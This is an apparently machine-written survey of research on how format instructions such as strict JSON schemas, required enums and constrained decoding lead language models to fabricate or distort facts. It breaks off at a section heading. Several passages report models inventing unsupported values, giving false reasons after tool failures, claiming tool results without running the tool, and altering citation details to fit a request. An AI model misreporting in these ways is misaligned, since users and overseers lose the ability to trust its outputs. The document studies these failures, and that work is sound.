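# Factual distortion under formatting constraints in language models

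## What does it mean for a format instruction to change a fact?

Many instructions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, specify the format of the answer: a form with every field filled, exactly ten items, fifty words at most, no commentary. Developers depend on these format instructions because an ordinary computer program cannot do much with a paragraph of prose. A format instruction changes a fact when it leads a model to state something false that the same model would not have stated in free text.

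For example, a company's help desk ticket might give the length of a phone call, the customer's plan, the priority (high) and the number of earlier contacts (three). It has only a note that nobody transcribed the call where the customer's words should be. A program gives a model this ticket and a form to fill in, with a field for the customer's sentiment.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) ran this case on several models and got quite different answers. A model can write "frustrated", presumably a guess from the priority and the earlier contacts. It can choose a value such as "insufficient_evidence" if the form allows one. It can also drop the form and explain in prose that it has nothing to go on, which is honest, but the program waiting for a form will treat the reply as a crash. In a free-text field, such as one for a representative quote from the customer, it can write "no quote available"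 and keep the form intact. One model, Claude Opus 4.8, returned a small form of its own design with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason, which software can at least read as a refusal.

Usman counts any concrete value here, including "frustrated", as fabricated, because the ticket contains no customer speech and the field has no way to mark a guess. The customer may well have been frustrated, and a human clerk might guess the same, but whoever reads the database later will take the word as a record of what the customer expressed. In this usage, a value is fabricated if the source gives no grounds for it, even if it happens to be true.

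### How a model fills in a form

A language model writes in tokens, which are small pieces of text. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and in English it averages about four characters, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* At each step the model predicts the next token and selects one from its vocabulary, as Microsoft's *Understanding tokens* describes. It adds that token to the text and bases its next choice on the longer text. So once a model has written the name of a sentiment field and an opening quotation mark, a sentiment word is a very natural continuation.

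The usual language for forms of this kind is JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, sets out the standard. A JSON object is a collection of names and values inside curly brackets, and a value can be text, a number, true, false, a list, another object, or null, a special word that developers commonly use for "nothing here". Two fields of the ticket form might come back like this:

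```
{
  "customer_sentiment": "frustrated",
  "representative_quote": "no quote available"
}
```

A schema formally describes an output's fields and the values each may take. Fields are optional unless the schema lists them as required, in which case a document that lacks them is invalid. *object*, a page of JSON Schema's official documentation, points out that writing null is different from leaving the field out. Null is also invalid wherever the schema calls for text. An enum is a field whose value must come from a fixed list, which JSON Schema's *Enumerated and constant values* describes as "a finite set of acceptable values". If the list for customer sentiment is "positive, negative, mixed, frustrated", a valid output cannot record that the call was not transcribed. Recording that requires an escape value, which is a value already on the list for such cases, such as null or "insufficient_evidence".

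None of this machinery checks whether a value is true. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes validation as sorting documents into those that fit the schema and those that do not. It forbids validation rules from accepting or rejecting a document based on anything besides the schema and the document itself. It allows that a separate scheme could check values against outside data, but leaves this out of scope. The value "frustrated" therefore passes validation whether or not the customer was frustrated.

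Commercial services can make the form even stricter. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the company's guide for developers, tells them to mark every field as required and to forbid any field that the schema does not name. Under those rules, a model cannot skip the sentiment or add a line about the missing transcript. The service has a separate channel for refusals, which the guide describes for requests that a model declines on safety grounds. For optional fields, the guide recommends allowing null, but this is easy to get wrong. In the guide's own example, a temperature unit may be text or null, but the enum lists only "F" and "C", so a null would fail under the ordinary rules of JSON Schema. The guide also warns that when the input has nothing to do with the schema, a model trying to fit it can hallucinate (produce plausible but false content).

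A developer can ask for a format in the prompt or enforce it in the decoder, the software that picks each token from the model's predictions. A model usually complies with a request in the prompt, but it can still answer in prose, as it did in the refusals on the support tickets. Enforcing the format in the decoder is called constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that the software determines after every token which tokens can validly come next, and lowers the probability of all others to zero. When the model is filling in the sentiment field, the decoder allows only tokens that begin or continue a listed sentiment, even if the model put most of its probability on another continuation.

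In OpenAI's 2024 test of complicated schemas, a model trained to follow them matched the schema 93% of the time, and enforcement raised that to 100%. The company added that the values could still be wrong. JSON mode, a weaker setting, guarantees valid JSON but not a match to any particular schema. Researchers disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it reduces accuracy more. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, trace most of the loss to the prompt, while *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it mainly to enforcement, based on a different set of models.

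### Four failures

People tend to put every false value in a structured answer under the one word "hallucination". At least four different things can go wrong.

- Fabrication is stating a specific value or source for which nothing real or given stands. Example: "frustrated", for a customer whose words nobody wrote down.
- Distortion is altering details of something real so that it appears to meet the request. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, gives the case of a paper from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that a model listed as an article in a journal of the IEEE, an engineering society.
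- Correction suppression is failing to correct a false claim inside a task when the model corrects the same claim on its own. Suppose a form asks for the year in which Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. A model writes 1921 and stops, although in conversation it would add that the prize was for his work on the photoelectric effect.
- Lower accuracy on answerable questions is the plainest of the four. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, solved 84.0% of 500 competition mathematics problems in free text and about nine points fewer when the prompt asked for JSON.

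Lee and colleagues call that last failure the format tax. They define it as accuracy with free-text answers minus accuracy on the same questions with a required format, so a positive number means the format lowered accuracy. The tax varies between models, and several recent commercial models in their tests lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

The division matters in practice because a check that catches one failure can miss another. Searching for a paper's title exposes a fabricated paper, but not a real one cited with the wrong journal. A field-by-field check of the Einstein form finds no error, because 1921 is the right year and the false claim is in the question. Remedies are limited in the same way. An escape value lets the model answer the support ticket honestly, but it doesn't help with a mathematics problem that the model could have solved in prose.

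Constraint violations and abstentions are not failures of truth, though they can look like failures. A constraint violation breaks the instruction, but its content may be fully accurate. Niimi asked for journal articles and often got real conference papers with correct details. Abstention is saying that the question cannot be answered from what is known or given. Both cause problems for the developer, since a program may fail to process them, and a benchmark that scores only compliance will score them lower. A reader who wants true statements should still rank them above a fabricated answer that follows the format.

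### Format constraints and content constraints

A format constraint, such as "Reply in JSON", fixes the shape of an output: its syntax, fields, length or number of items. A content constraint, such as "journal articles only", limits what the answer may be about or refer to. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a format specifies presentation, so moving an answer into it should leave the quality of the answer unchanged.

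Real prompts usually mix content and format constraints. Niimi's prompt, for example, asks for ten famous peer-reviewed journal articles on a topic in computer science, as a JSON list, with every field filled and no additional explanation. The journal requirement is about content and the rest is about format. Niimi deliberately chose topics where most of the important work appears at conferences, so the content constraint was hard to meet from memory. Because the count was fixed, the model could not list only the articles it was sure of, and because explanation was banned, it could not add a note that the best-known papers are not in journals.

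Field names can also carry assumptions about facts. Niimi's form has slots for journal, volume, number and pages. A preprint, a paper posted online before any journal has accepted it, has no volume number. The slots are formally only part of the output's shape, but combined with an instruction to fill every field, they presuppose a published journal article. A model describing a preprint must then either break the form or make up the missing numbers. This is probably why mixed prompts are so common. A developer who designs a form is also deciding what kind of object it can describe, and may not notice doing so.

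A required enum without an escape value is a borderline case between changing the format and changing the question. It removes "there is no evidence" from the possible answers, even though it looks like a pure format instruction. One could object that the model is then answering a different question, namely which of the listed words fits best. This objection has some merit. It does not make the output any truer, but it does affect what one can conclude from an experiment.

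### The free-text baseline

To show that a format caused a falsehood, an experimenter has to give the same model the same input and question, change only the format, and compare the result with a free-text answer. Without that baseline, the experimenter can't tell whether the model would have stated the same falsehood anyway.

Usman's experiment follows this plan but adds a middle step. Each input appears once with a request for a few sentences of prose, once with a JSON form that has escape values, and once with a JSON form that has none. The middle version partly answers the objection about the changed question, because it separates the effect of writing in JSON from the effect of having no permitted way to abstain. On the support tickets, GPT-5.5 abstained in prose and in JSON with an escape value, but filled in a sentiment every time when the escape value was removed. For that model,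 the change came from the missing escape value rather than from JSON syntax. Usman also ran tickets with the transcript included, and the models filled in the form correctly. This control is needed because a model that refused everything would otherwise appear honest.

Niimi's study lacks this comparison because it tests how writing out reasoning before answering affects a model working under these constraints. Every condition uses the same form and the same journal requirement, so we cannot use the differences between conditions to work out how much of the false metadata came from the JSON, the ten items or the ban on commentary.

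It is hard to change the format and keep everything else constant. *Inference for Reasoning Models* recorded an accuracy of 0.272 for a Qwen model and traced the figure to reasoning text that had been cut off too early, not to JSON. Scoring can also mislead. Lee and colleagues found that their automatic scorer kept missing correct mathematical answers wrapped in unfamiliar markup, which made the format look worse than it was, so they switched to a language model as judge. Usman scores the forms with a program and the prose with a language-model judge. A second judge agreed with the first 93% of the time, which is decent, but the forms and the prose are still scored by different methods. A gap of a few points between them would therefore not mean much, though a jump from never to always would.

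The baseline can also show that the format did not cause an error. In a companion test, Usman gave models a social-media post with its reply count but none of the replies, and asked how people were reacting. Qwen2.5 7B made up a reaction in every JSON answer, but it also did so in every prose answer, so the JSON format could not have raised the error rate.

A false value in valid JSON does not by itself show that the format caused the error. The model may not know the answer or may have misread the document, and would then have made the same mistake in a sentence. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) reports that even models whose output almost always fits the schema get 17 to 31% of the values wrong. That rate alone does not show how many of those values would also have been wrong in prose.

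Enforcing a format can sharply increase the number of well-formed errors without creating many new errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested small models with JSON either requested in the prompt or enforced in the decoder. Enforcement raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 61.5% to 100%, and the share that fit the schema but had a wrong answer from 49.5% to 88.9%. Accuracy fell by only 8.7 points, from 19.7% to 11.0%, so about 31 points of the 39-point rise in well-formed errors came from answers that were already wrong without enforcement, in JSON that was malformed or did not fit the schema. Because both conditions asked for JSON, the 8.7-point drop measures the effect of enforcing the format rather than requesting it, and the comparison does not show how accurate free-text answers would have been.

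## What do models do when a required field has no true answer?

When an input lacks a value that a form requires, a model can invent one, use an escape value if the schema has one, or violate the required format. Models differ widely in which they do. The PhantomFill results support Usman's stronger conclusion, that "the form itself causes hallucination", very clearly for one of the thirteen models, partly for a few others, and barely or not at all for the rest.

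### Posts with no visible replies

The support tickets were the smaller of Usman's two tests, with twenty items. In the larger test, the model has to describe reactions it cannot see. The test uses forty invented social-media posts on health claims, city policy, finance, parenting and consumer products. Each post comes with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but not the text of any reply.

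The three formats are the same as for the tickets. In JSON with escape values, the model can write "insufficient_evidence" in an enum and null in a text field or list. In strict JSON, which has no escape values, it must pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction.

As with the tickets, Usman included controls, which in this case were posts with three visible replies that agreed with one another. The language-model judge that scores the prose flagged no fabrication in the control answers, which suggests that it was not marking every confident answer as false.

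Nine of the thirteen models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them), with 0.8 to 26 billion parameters. The other four are commercial. Most cells in the table are based on 40 trials, and the two JSON cells for Claude Opus 4.8 are based on 53. Each percentage is the share of answers with a fabricated reaction.

| Model | Free text | JSON with escape values | Strict JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
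| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% (broke the form every time) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% (usually broke the form) |
| Gemma4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Six other open-weight models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The result is clearest for GPT-5.5, which fabricated a reaction in one of forty prose trials and in all forty strict JSON trials. In strict JSON, for example, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that do not exist. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval for the prose rate ends at 13% and the interval for strict JSON starts at 91%. The model never fabricated a reaction in JSON with escape values, so the cause must be the missing escape value, as it was on the tickets.

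### Does the form cause the fabrication?

The open-weight models usually fabricated answers even in free text, at rates from 65% to 100%. Requiring strict JSON raised those rates by about nine points on average. Three of the nine models, including Qwen2.5 7B, already fabricated every answer in free text. Only Gemma4 e4B showed a large increase, from 65% to 100%.

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) found similar behavior in two of the same models when they answered in prose, with no required fields to fill. The test gave them reference material that covered only part of a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. A one-sentence instruction to stay within the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

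Claude Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction from GPT-5.5 in Usman's test. It fabricated in 55% of its prose answers, but with strict JSON that had no escape values, it refused all forty times and explained in prose why it could not fill the fields honestly. When the form did have escape values, it fabricated in 58% of trials, even though it could have answered honestly. Perhaps the strict form makes the conflict between honesty and the format obvious, but Usman did not test this.

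Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the absent crowd in nearly every trial, whatever the format. Gemma4 26B fabricated less in JSON with escape values (60%) than in prose (88%), so it chose the escape value in 40% of trials. This contradicts Usman's summary that all nine open-weight models ignore the option. Gemma4 26B seems to have done better with a form that offered "insufficient_evidence" than with an open question that didn't mention abstaining.

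The table better supports a narrower claim, that removing every permitted way to abstain forces a model that would otherwise have abstained to either invent a value or break the required format. GPT-5.5 invented values, while Claude Opus 4.8, which never fabricated in prose, mostly broke the format. Most models in the table face no such conflict because they would have invented a reaction anyway.

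### How far to trust the numbers

PhantomFill is the work of a single independent researcher, Usman, who has released the scripts, the scoring program and more than 4,500 model outputs so others can check it. The test items come from templates, so new ones are easy to produce, but forty posts are less varied than forty real situations would be. The published confidence intervals treat the posts as independent trials, so they are probably too narrow.

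I would worry more that Usman reached the commercial models through coding tools, which are programs that let a model write and run software.

GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and the three Claude models in Anthropic's Claude Code. These tools can add instructions that outside users do not see. Usman argues that hidden instructions would shrink the jump from prose to strict JSON, but does not test this.

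The software that runs a model can strongly affect how it behaves. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined models that claimed a result without successfully using the tool meant to supply it. In hundreds of runs, a commercial model wrote its tool request and its final answer together, and the software accepted the answer without running the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 61% of runs in this setup and in 93.5% when it used its native calling format. Software may therefore partly explain why GPT-5.5, which ran in Codex, fills the strict form while Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran in Claude Code, refuses it. The differences among the three Claude models are harder to explain this way, because all three ran in Claude Code.

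### Which fields attract invented values

On the support tickets, Usman scored each field separately for GPT-5.5. The model invented a value for the sentiment enum in 20 of 20 trials, complaints for the list in 3 of 20, and a customer quote in none. This suggests checking required enums with no escape value first, because they leave no room for a disclaimer.

Models also choose the nearest listed value when the right one is absent. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, had models search for certified pre-owned cars through a commercial service whose documentation gave the possible conditions as "used or new". All 23 calls set the condition to "used". A certified pre-owned car is a used car, so this is not exactly false, but the search was broader than the user's request and returned 21 plausible results. The service accepted a code for certified cars, and the problem disappeared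 once the researchers put the full list of codes into the schema.

Some benchmarks would miss this kind of error. *PEN-STACK* (2026), which tests models on planning changes to genomes, classifies each required field as an unsupported assertion, a qualified estimate, an abstention, a missing field or a parsing failure. But it does not score the one field whose value is a category, and in Usman's ticket test the category was the field that GPT-5.5 always invented.

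Whether a model invents an answer depends on whom the form describes as well as the type of field. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fabricated the mood of a crowd in 90% of strict JSON trials but refused to fill in the customer ticket form in all 20 trials. Usman suggests that training may lead models to treat inventing one person's words as more harmful than summarizing a crowd. The ticket form also asks for a verbatim quote, which makes the invention much more obvious, so the two tests differ in more than their subject. A good result on one form is weak evidence of how a model will handle another.

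### Enforced forms and contrary instructions

For five open-weight models, Usman ruled out refusals in prose by using constrained decoding. They fabricated in 98 to 100% of trials without escape values and in 100% with them. The escape value was always available to the decoder, but across 203 trials no model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. (The five cells in Usman's table add up to 200.)

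Twelve answers did use "insufficient_evidence" for a fourth field, the level of controversy. A typical answer rated the sentiment positive, listed three themes, quoted an invented reaction, and then reported too little evidence on controversy. Usman takes this as a sign that the models notice the escape value but avoid it wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. Nine of the twelve came from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B, so the support for a claim about what models notice is thin.

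The choice of models is a more serious limitation of this test. All five had fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so they would probably have described a reaction under any format. GPT-5.5 would have been a much better test of enforcement because it abstains in prose and uses escape values when it has them, but Usman did not run it under constrained decoding.

Usman also told models not to infer sentiment and to state when they had no reaction data. In free text, under an earlier wording of the task, this instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. In strict JSON, it made no difference for four of the six models, including GPT-5.5, which fabricated every time with or without it. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote null in every field. Claude Opus 4.8 resisted fabricating even without the instruction.

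Usman describes this as the schema outranking the instruction. However, each model had only ten trials, and ten fabrications out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%. The developer had also given the model conflicting orders, since the form required a sentiment and the instruction forbade one. The result does show that a warning that works in prose can fail once someone adds a strict form. This failure could easily go unnoticed in a company where one team writes the prompt and another designs the schema.

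### The cost of refusing

When asked for strict JSON, Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided fabrication by breaking the required format in all 40 trials. Claude Opus 4.8 did the same in 39 of 53 trials. In the other 14, Opus fabricated an answer about seven times and otherwise responded honestly in valid JSON, mostly with a refusal object like the one it wrote for the tickets.

With either kind of refusal, the program still doesn't get the form it expected. On the social-media posts, Usman found that only GPT-5.5 in JSON with escape values avoided both fabrication and format errors.

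Whether a crash or an invented value is worse depends on the job. A crash in an overnight batch of tickets is a nuisance that someone will investigate, but an invented sentiment can stay in a database for years.

### Tool calls with missing arguments

A model also fills in a form when it calls a tool, an external program such as a weather service or a customer database. The form's fields are the tool's arguments, which the model usually writes in JSON. If a user asks for the weather without naming a city, the honest response is to ask which city.

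In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) removed one required argument from each of 1,062 questions. They compared the probabilities that models assigned to four prepared responses: answering directly, calling the tool, asking for the missing detail, and saying that they could not help. Llama 3.1 70B gave the tool call the highest probability for 1,009 questions (95%), compared with 365 (34%) for Qwen 2.5 72B and 332 (31%) for xLAM 7B, a small model specialized in tool use.

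These rates are easier to interpret alongside those for complete requests. Llama favored the call for almost all of those too, so it barely distinguished complete requests from incomplete ones. Qwen favored the call for 86% of complete requests but only 34% of incomplete ones. xLAM's low rate on incomplete requests is less impressive because it favored the call for only 58% of complete ones, and often preferred to ask for information the user had already given.

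These models did not have to call the tool, since asking was one of the four options. The test therefore measures how readily they fill in a form even when a better response is available, which is closer to the behavior of Usman's open-weight models than to GPT-5.5's. The models date from 2024, and the prepared responses they chose may differ from what they would write on their own.

More recent results again show sharp differences between models. Li and colleagues gave models a search tool with twenty parameters for tasks that needed only three. Two models filled in a parameter they could not know, such as a marker for the next page of results, in every call (58 of 58 and 67 of 67). Five others never did (0 of 72). One model filled every visible field with an asterisk, a wildcard it had made up. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for the company whose service carried the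 calls, though it is hard to see how that would produce such a split between models.

A missing argument is also different from a missing tool. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a user who said "fill up my car" without giving an amount, and Qwen3-8B correctly asked how many liters. When the researchers removed the refueling function, the same model skipped the refueling and started the engine without mentioning the omission. A model can continue the task by asking for a missing detail, but it has to notice that a tool is absent before it can tell the user that part of the task is impossible.

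### When the tool returns nothing usable

Sometimes a model makes a valid tool call, but the result lacks the value it needs. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as account balances and stock levels in fictional company systems. The model had to call a tool, which always failed to return a usable value. It then answered in prose, so the format did not require a number.

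Across 688 questions, 14.1% of the answers were dishonest, meaning the model either stated a value the tool's result could not support or gave a false reason for withholding one. The rate was 0% when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value. These figures include answers that merely repeated the unusable text as if it were the value, so they overstate how often the model made up a number.

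The researchers then required the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was OK or FAILED. Dishonest answers fell to 0.87%. Asking the model to check the result, without giving it a named way to report failure, left the rate at 6.54%. The status line works much like an escape value, because it gives the model a recognized way to say it has no answer. It may not explain the whole drop, since the same instruction also listed the cases that count as failure, including nulls and redacted text.

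This result fits GPT-5.5's behavior on Usman's forms, though the model and task differ. Both models were far more honest when they had an explicit way to report a missing value.

### Documents with blank fields

Companies often use models to copy information from invoices, tax forms and contracts into a database. Many of these documents have blanks, which the model should record as null. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) describes inventing values for blank fields as the characteristic failure on dense forms. The benchmark comes from LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software, and the company's own product ranks first on it. The benchmark gives credit for a correct null, but its main accuracy score combines blank and filled fields, so a high score does not show how well a system handles blanks.

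A different benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes omissions from hallucinations. It counts an omission when the document has a value but the output lacks the field, and a hallucination when the correct value is null but the model supplies something else. Its main results, the share of valid JSON and the share of fields that pass, do not separate the two. To know how often a system will invent a missing invoice date, a buyer would need the hallucination rate for fields whose correct value is null.

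Some benchmark prompts require the behavior that Usman counts as fabrication. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests information extraction from images, instructs the model to write a hash sign when it cannot find the value for a required text field. For a required enum field, the model should normally use the first value on the list if the schema specifies no default. A reader can recognize the hash sign as a placeholder but cannot tell the enum value from one the model found in the document.

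### Multiple-choice questions with no correct option

A multiple-choice question is in effect a required enum. If the correct option is missing and the model may reply only with a letter, every allowed reply is wrong. Researchers have studied this case for longer than they have studied JSON forms, and it has the advantage that they can first check whether the model knows the answer.

*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models on simple additions with two wrong answers and the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". In one example, the sum is 0 + 0 and the options are 1 and 4. GPT-4o solved every addition when one option was correct, but never objected or gave the right sum when both were wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected or gave the right sum in 99% of cases when the prompt warned that the answer might not be among the options, and almost never without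 the warning.

The researchers also ran four models without the instruction to reply only with a letter, and objections became more common. This comparison is the most relevant to format because the question and options stayed the same. Letting the models reason in writing first also raised the rate of objections considerably. When the options were random nouns such as "chair" and "apple", GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked one, while Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2-Math-7B objected every time.

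Allowing a model to abstain reduces wrong answers but doesn't eliminate them. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) tested GPT-4o on questions altered to have no correct option, with a prompt that allowed it to respond "no answer" if none was correct. GPT-4o did so for about 60% of the questions and picked a wrong option for the other 40%.

Newer models do better, at least in mathematics. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 mathematics problems with up to ten options and removed the correct one. They let the models reason in writing, told them to abstain if no option was valid, and announced a penalty for wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 5, which is newer than the Sonnet 4.6 in Usman's test, still chose a wrong option in 20.7% of cases, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5 and 9.9% for Gemini 3.0 Flash.

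Inability to solve the problems does not explain most of these errors. When Kim and Jung counted only the problems that a model had solved in every earlier run, the error rates fell by about one percentage point, to 19.4%, 10.2% and 9.1%. A few of the remaining options may have been defensible answers, although the researchers tried to filter those out. The rates may be higher outside mathematics. GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time on 340 questions from many subjects, compared with 14.4% in mathematics, but the two sets differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

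When the instruction mentioned only the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option in 31.2% of the problems it could reliably solve. Saying explicitly that there might be no valid option cut this to 9.1%. Doubling the penalty changed almost nothing. Ordinary forms rarely warn that a valid option might be missing, so the rates in everyday use could well be closer to 31.2%.

Models are also less likely to choose "none of the above" when the wrong options are plausible. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists where "none of the above" was the only correct answer. The models chose it for 93 to 100% of lists made up of random items, but for only 7 to 37% of lists based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. This is a problem for forms like the support ticket, where "frustrated" is a plausible guess. When the court lists didn't include "none of the above",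 the models' average confidence in their wrong choices was between 0.74 and 0.87, so a filter that discards only low-confidence answers would let many of them through.

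## Do models alter facts they know in order to fit the request?

Sometimes a model has probably learned the true answer, but that answer does not fit the request. The model can give it anyway and break the instruction, or change the facts until they fit. Niimi's experiment with academic references found both. When the models reasoned before answering, 11 to 13% of their references were real papers with false journal details. They also listed many more genuine journal articles than without reasoning, a gain that gets little attention in the paper.

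### Ten journal articles per topic

In January 2026, Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to each name ten famous journal articles on each of 25 computer-science topics, such as diffusion models and federated learning, without searching the web. Each model ran with and without thinking, a mode in which the model writes out reasoning before its visible answer. Gemini 3 Flash cannot turn thinking off entirely, so its runs without thinking used the minimum setting. This produced 250 references per model in each mode.

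The model had to fill in every field without explanation and rate its confidence, from 0 to 100, that each paper existed exactly as described.

Twenty undergraduates looked up the titles on Google Scholar and wrote down the real details, which Niimi then reviewed. The review included checking whether preprints had later appeared in journals, since a correct journal reference could otherwise have been mistaken for a distortion.

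One of the distorted references was for Autoformer, a method for forecasting time series. The paper that introduced it appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, but a model with thinking on listed it as a journal article:

| Field | Real reference | Model's reference |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Wu, Xu, Wang and Long | Same |
| Year | 2021 | Same |
| Title | Autoformer: Decomposition Transformers… | Same |
| Journal | Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems (the NeurIPS proceedings) | IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering |
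| Volume | 34 | 35 |
| Number | None | 10 |
| Pages | 22419–22430 | 1–15 |

Someone who knows the paper would recognize it at once from the authors and title, and might never look at the journal.

When they answered without thinking first, the models usually gave the paper's real venue and ignored the journal requirement. One listed Informer, another forecasting paper, under the proceedings of the AAAI conference, with the correct volume, number and pages. Every field was accurate, but Informer was not a journal article.

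### How thinking changed the references

The table shows the share of references with each fault. A constraint violation here is a real conference paper or preprint that the model presented as such.

| | GPT-5.2, no thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal thinking | Gemini 3 Flash, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distortion | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |
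| Fabrication | 8.0% | 10.8% | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| None of the three | 12.4% | 65.2% | 21.2% | 49.2% |

Niimi gives GPT-5.2's fabrication rate without thinking as 8.8%, but also reports 20 fabricated references out of 250, which is 8.0%. The reported 2.8-point difference between the modes with and without thinking is also consistent with the lower figure, so 8.8% is probably a misprint.

The last row does not appear in the paper. It is 100% minus the shares of the three faults, which assumes that no reference has more than one of them. This seems safe, because a model cannot present a paper as a conference paper and disguise it as a journal article in the same reference.

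Niimi concludes that models with thinking replace honest violations with distortions that are hard to detect. Judging by the last row, this seems to describe only a minority of the changes. With thinking, GPT-5.2 produced 154 fewer violations, 15 more distortions, 7 more fabrications and 132 more references with none of these faults. Gemini produced 100 fewer violations, 15 more distortions, 15 more fabrications and 70 more references with none of these faults. So about 86% of the gain in compliance for GPT-5.2, and 70% for Gemini, came from listing real journal articles.

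A reference with none of the three faults can still contain mistakes. One model, answering without thinking, listed the journal article "Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks" with the wrong year, volume and number, and left out one author.

A separate accuracy score puts bounds on how much such mistakes matter. GPT-5.2 with thinking gave 166 references with fully correct details. Even if those included all 33 of its violations, at least 133 were correct references to journal articles. Without thinking, it gave at most 31. The bounds are much closer for Gemini, which gave at least 58 correct journal references with thinking and at most 53 without.

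With thinking, GPT-5.2's count of fully correct references, whether to journal articles or not, rose from 140 to 166, while Gemini's fell from 158 to 123. A Gemini user who wanted real papers with accurate details, and did not mind where they had appeared, would have done better with minimal thinking.

The distortion figures look worse as a share of the conference papers and preprints that the models listed. Without thinking, GPT-5.2 listed 199 of these and presented 12 (6%) as journal articles. With thinking, it listed only 60 but presented 27 (45%) as journal articles. Gemini's share rose from 9% to 33%. Thinking made the models much less likely to list a paper of the wrong kind, but far more likely to give a false journal for those they did list.

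The rise in distortion is statistically significant at the 5% level for both models, but the rise in fabrication is significant only for Gemini. The test treats all 250 references as independent, although they came in 25 lists of ten. References in the same list can easily share a fault, so the test somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

### Did the models know the real details?

Calling this an alteration implies that the model knew where Autoformer was published. Niimi argues that it should have known, because Autoformer is widely cited and earlier work found that GPT-4.1 reproduced references to papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word. This is plausible, but the experiment did not include simply asking the same model where Autoformer was published, and a correct answer would have been much better evidence.

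Without that check, ordinary memory errors could explain some of the distortions. Thinking led the models to replace many familiar conference papers. If the replacements were less familiar, the models may have misremembered some as journal articles.

Models make many mistakes of this kind even when nothing pushes them toward a journal. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models, including Gemini 3 Flash, each paper's title and authors and asked for its reference in BibTeX, a standard bibliography format. The models could search the web. They got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

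Random errors should sometimes turn a journal article into a conference paper too. Niimi counted only changes in the direction of the request, so the results cannot show whether errors in that direction were unusually common. But the distortion rate roughly doubled while the prompt and topics stayed the same, which suggests that something beyond ordinary error was involved.

Niimi did not analyze the models' reasoning, which might have shown whether they knew the facts they altered. A model that wrote "this was at NeurIPS, but the user wants a journal" would clearly have known the correct venue. The paper also gives no results for the confidence ratings, though a low rating on the Autoformer reference would at least have warned the user. Without this evidence, Niimi's label of "constraint-based sycophancy" describes the models' answers more than the process that produced them.

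### Which instruction was responsible?

Every condition used the same prompt, so the experiment cannot show how much the journal requirement, the filled fields and the ban on explanation each contributed to the distortion.

The journal requirement seems the most likely cause of Autoformer's false journal, since nothing else in the prompt gave the model a reason to replace the NeurIPS proceedings. The form probably contributed to the false issue number. The real Autoformer reference has no issue number, so a model told to fill every field would have had to invent one or write something like "none", even if it had named NeurIPS correctly. Informer's conference proceedings do have an issue number, so a model could fill in every field for that paper truthfully.

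The ban on explanation may also matter, at least for GPT-5.2. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested models on several tasks, including writing without a particular letter. GPT-5.2 failed that task 493 times, and in 443 of those failures it had said the task was infeasible, in an explanation that contained the forbidden letter. Avoiding a letter is very different from recalling a reference, but the result suggests that this model often objects when it cannot meet a requirement. Niimi's prompt, which did not allow explanations, gave it no way to do so. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a relative of the other model in Niimi's experiment, did not object in any of its 77 failures.

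### Restricting the publication date

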